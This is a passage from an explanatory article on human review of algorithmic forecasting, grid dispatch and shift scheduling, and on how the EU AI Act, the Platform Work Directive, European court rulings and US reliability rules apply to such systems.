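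Green's argument is strongest where a reviewer's approval is the only safeguard. It gives less reason to remove a grid operator who can consult a simulation and refuse a switching action. It also concerns government decisions, many of which affect people's rights, so a company can't dismiss it just because reviewers at a parts retailer increased profits.

### Making review useful

Companies can start by reviewing fewer decisions. In the forecasting trial, Kesavan and colleagues divided the products into ten equal groups by margin. The top two groups accounted for 97% of the net benefit from merchants' adjustments, while in three of the lower groups the adjustments reduced profits. Merchants had changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products. Reviewing only the top fifth by margin would have kept almost all the benefit. However, the researchers found this pattern after the trial,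 so a new test might show a smaller advantage.

Using a learned model's own confidence to choose cases for review is risky, because its confidence may be high even when its decision is wrong, if conditions are unfamiliar. Choosing by a product's age or margin is safer, since a program can check these without relying on the model. On a power grid, the equivalent might be a line out of service or a load outside the range that engineers tested.

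People can also prevent extreme prices by setting limits in advance, without reviewing each price. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) reports that pricing programs that tracked competitors once pushed a textbook's price to $23 million, and that a mistake priced thousands of products at £0.01, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyses a design in which a person uses their knowledge to limit the algorithm's decisions. If an analyst allows prices between £8 and £15, for example, the program raises a proposed price of £0.01 to £8. The limits need occasional review, because they would also block a correct price of £16.

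Recording the reason for each override helps a company decide what to change. If a warehouse manager writes that a dip in packages is temporary, engineers can check whether the work returned and, if it did, add that pattern to the model. If packers write that an arrangement is too difficult, the objective may need to include packing time. Managers need to be able to give honest reasons without being punished, since hidden hours and false time records would also give the software inaccurate data.

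In a laboratory experiment and a field study, *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* tested a method that uses people's forecasts while training a forecasting model. The method was more accurate than established methods, including letting people adjust the finished forecast.

A company should test the reviewer and the system as a pair, because a skilled person and a good algorithm can make worse decisions together than the algorithm makes alone. Randomly ignoring some overrides is a fair way to test reviews of discounts, but it would be reckless to ignore an operator's decision to keep a power line in service. Grid operators and airlines can instead use a simulator, hide some bad recommendations among good ones, and count how many bad ones people accept and how many good ones they reject.

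Simulators can also let staff practise working without the software. A useful rehearsal would also remove some of the data, since Southwest's schedulers lost track of their crews when they needed to reassign them. Some systems allow staff to test the fallback during normal operation. The Trane cooling trials switched between the learned controller and the old one every day, so building staff knew that the old one still worked.

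## What does the law require when these decisions are automated?

In the European Union, a company's duties depend mainly on what its automated system is meant to do. A program that assigns shifts according to workers' punctuality will face strict rules, but one that minimises the cost of running a power grid probably won't. Those rules take effect in December 2027, so for now workers rely mostly on older laws about discrimination and personal data. On the US grid, the organisation in charge remains responsible, whatever software it uses.

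### How the AI Act sorts systems

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses and sets detailed requirements for others, which it calls high-risk. Two high-risk groups matter most for dispatch and scheduling:

- safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure, which covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity
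- systems that decide the terms of people's work, monitor or evaluate workers, or allocate tasks on the basis of behaviour or personal traits.

Systems that dispatch ambulances, police or firefighters, or decide which calls come first, are also high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider (the company that develops a system) can't take it out of the high-risk group just by requiring human involvement. The provider can claim an exemption for a narrow task, such as finding a time for a job interview, but not if the system profiles people, for example by scoring their reliability.

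The table gives some of the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page and its companion page, *Employment*.

| What the system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or grid stability | Yes |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No |
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes |
| Analyses traffic without changing anything | No |
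| Assigns shifts using punctuality and declined offers | Yes |
| Sets ride-hailing drivers' pay using their ratings | Yes |
| Suggests busy areas that couriers are free to ignore | No |

The guidelines are not law. The Commission published them in May 2026 as a draft for comment. It planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company.

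### Is a cost-minimising dispatch model a safety component?

Under the European Union's AI Act, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a system meant solely to optimise performance doesn't meet the first of these tests.

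A dispatch model that only minimises cost therefore fails the first test. The answer is less clear if the model also has to keep every line within its rating, because that limit exists partly to prevent damage.

The second test is harder to dismiss, because a model that overloads a line can damage equipment and endanger people, whatever its provider intended. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte concludes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough to make a system a safety component.

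The Commission's draft, written before the amendment, is narrower. For critical infrastructure, it counts only systems that directly protect the physical installation and excludes those that merely reduce costs or improve efficiency. Another law firm, McCann FitzGerald, calls the result "a narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

One of the European Commission's examples shows how narrow the high-risk category is. An AI system forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes under human supervision. The Commission accepts that a fault could lead to poor dispatch and affect the grid's stability, but still puts the system outside the high-risk category because it sees no direct link between the forecast and the harm.

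A learned model that sends instructions to power plants has a more direct link to harm, so it resembles the system that changes traffic lights more than the one that only analyses traffic. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. If an independent program checks every dispatch and other devices disconnect overloaded lines, the model probably isn't a safety component. Without those protections, there is a much stronger case for treating it as one.

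If a utility used a learned model as the check that decides which dispatches are safe, that check could be high-risk even when the optimiser isn't, because the check's main purpose would be to prevent harm.

The European Commission would further limit the infrastructure category to organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical, so the same software could be high-risk at one utility but not at another. A utility doesn't have to tell its supplier that it has this status, though it can use the contract to require a compliant system.

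Some of the examples are also hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it does so to support decisions on load distribution, but not if it does so for an operator to check, because it then only adds to the information the operator has. Both descriptions could fit the same product, so its classification may depend largely on how the provider words its purpose.

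In a cloud computing centre, a fire-alarm controller is high-risk, but a system that predicts network load is not. A machine-learning cooling controller that saves energy, with separate equipment enforcing the temperature limits, looks more like the load-prediction system.

### Does matching by location count?

According to the draft guidelines, a system that assigns jobs only by distance should generally not be high-risk. The same applies to one that uses workers' stated availability or a qualification the job requires, such as a forklift permit. These criteria must not serve as proxies for nationality or ethnicity. Punctuality, response times, customer ratings and the share of offers a worker accepts count as behaviour or personal traits.

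DiDi's ride-hailing system gives less weight to matches that are likely to end in a cancellation. If a company in the EU made a small change to such a system and based the prediction on each driver's own record, it would be allocating work by behaviour. Moving the prediction to a separate program wouldn't change this, because the Commission treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system.

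A system that matches by location alone may also be high-risk if it sets drivers' pay, because it then decides the terms of their work. The Commission's example is a platform that pays drivers less per ride when they have low ratings or take longer to finish trips.

Rosters raise a similar problem because working time, leave and rest are all terms of employment. Refusing a leave request is one of the Commission's examples of a decision that affects those terms. An airline's AI system that used only availability and qualifications might avoid the rule on allocating tasks but still be high-risk because it decided who got a holiday. Minor daily decisions, such as when someone takes lunch during a shift, don't count.

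### Testing, logs and oversight

Under the version of the law on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must manage a high-risk system's risks for as long as it is in use. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design where they can, and keep reviewing them. They must also test the system before release against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance.

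Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider allows at most one proposed roster in 10,000 to break a rest rule. If testing finds three in 10,000, the provider has to improve the system or add a safeguard. Choosing the threshold before testing stops the provider from lowering the standard to whatever its model achieves. The law requires only that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable" and doesn't set the threshold.

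The provider's duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information. That may exclude some of the harm that arises when many optimisers act together. The maker of a car-charging program can add a random delay, but it can't control its competitors' programs.

The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, has its own duties. The main ones on the European Commission's *Article 26* page are to:

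- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work
- stop using the system, and notify the provider and the authorities, if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

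A company that builds a system for its own use has both sets of duties.

These duties don't require a person to approve every decision. The deployer can organise its staff as it likes, provided it carries out the oversight measures the provider specifies. But capable reviewers can make decisions worse, as in the retail trials, so meeting this requirement doesn't prove that the oversight works.

The logs could help a driver challenge a decision made two months earlier, or help an engineer investigate an overload. A company must keep them for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it.

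### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and employment systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards, which would give companies a recognised way to comply, weren't ready, and some countries hadn't set up the authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. Keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs and might have forced them to redo their tests once the standards appeared.

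However, workers have to wait another sixteen months for the protection. The shortage of standards is a good reason to postpone complicated tests, but an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell staff that software is ranking them or to save the software's logs. The regulation postponed these simpler duties too.

Waiting also lets more systems avoid the rules. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A scheduling program released in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years. The European Union doesn't specify in its explanation of this exemption whether retraining counts as a design change, which matters for learned optimisers because some retrain every day.

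Companies already face some obligations. Rules on telling people when they are dealing with an AI system have applied since August, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026), a law and business website. Depending on the breach, fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, strengthens the rights of drivers and couriers who work through apps. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. It covers automated systems that allocate work or set pay, including those that use only location, so it applies to systems that the AI Act's high-risk rules leave out.

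Platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use, what kinds of decisions those systems make and which factors matter most. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and have a person review it. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or pay compensation.

Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing these systems or changing them substantially, and must assess the systems' effects at least every two years. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state.

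A driver who gets a poor match every few minutes would have little use for an explanation of each one. Consultation may achieve more, because it can happen before the company sets the optimiser's objective. Workers' representatives could, for example, ask a platform to count waiting time when it compares drivers' earnings. The directive gives them a right to be consulted, but the platform can still refuse what they ask for.

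Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had fully implemented the directive by the deadline, according to the Hungarian news site 444, which cites a survey by EUobserver. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. The European Commission estimates that about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and which of these rights they can use now depends on where they live.

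### What courts did with older laws

European courts had ruled on automated scheduling before either law applied. In December 2020, a court in Bologna considered how Deliveroo let its couriers book shifts. Deliveroo's program ranked couriers by reliability and by how often they worked at busy times, and let those with higher scores choose their shifts first. Couriers lost points if they missed a booked shift without cancelling at least 24 hours earlier, whatever the reason.

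The court ruled that this was indirect discrimination. The program's objective gave no weight to the reason for an absence, so the program treated a courier who was on strike the same as one who didn't turn up. This put people who took part in union action at a disadvantage. The court didn't need to find that anyone had intended to punish strikers, or to examine the program's code. It ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000 to the unions that had brought the case.

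Drivers for Uber and the Indian ride-hailing company Ola went to court in Amsterdam under data-protection law. The law gives people rights when a company makes a decision about them solely by automated means and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. A district court mostly sided with Uber in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of that decision in April 2023.

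Uber had argued that its staff reviewed the cases of drivers whose accounts it closed for suspected fraud. The appeal court found that human involvement in several of these cases was little more than symbolic. It also held that drivers were entitled to information about automated decisions on trips and pay. Ola had to give its drivers information about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it kept on them.

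The rulings show that laws older than the AI Act can deal with both a bad objective and a reviewer in name only. But somebody has to notice the harm, pay for a case and wait for the result. The Amsterdam drivers waited two years for their appeal. The AI Act requires testing that is meant to find such problems before a system goes into use.

### The US approach

US law makes specific organisations responsible for keeping the grid reliable, whatever tools they use. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the standards, and FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves and can enforce them. Organisations that run the grid must register and put certified operators in their control rooms. If an operator follows a program's bad advice and breaks a standard, the registered organisation is responsible for the violation.

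The standards judge how an organisation runs the grid, so they avoid the European argument over what counts as a safety component. They also cover conventional solvers and spreadsheets, which can cause the same overload as a neural network. However, they don't give a regulator a list of the learned models an organisation uses. New York has ordered utilities to report their uses of AI in an attempt to fill that gap.

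Worker protections vary by state. An Illinois law passed in 2024, with effect from January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it for employment decisions. California's legislature went further with the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools. Fair-workweek laws in some cities and states regulate the schedule itself, so they apply whether or not software produces it.

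### When a vendor's model is wrong

Suppose a utility buys a demand forecast from a software vendor for $20,000 a year. The forecast misses a cold night, and the utility has to spend an extra $100,000 on emergency power. The contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fee.

In the United States, the utility remains responsible for reliability and has to pay the other $80,000, though it may be able to pass the cost on to its customers. The vendor isn't a registered organisation, so it has no duty under the reliability standards to test the forecast or disclose its weaknesses. The utility has to negotiate for testing and disclosure in the contract, and a small utility may have little bargaining power.

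In the EU, the AI Act would require the vendor to test the forecast only if it were high-risk, and the Commission's examples put demand forecasts outside that group. If the product were a high-risk safety component, the vendor would have to manage its risks and the utility would have to monitor it. Authorities could fine either of them for failing to. A fine wouldn't repay the utility or a customer who lost power, so they would have to seek compensation under the contract or other laws.
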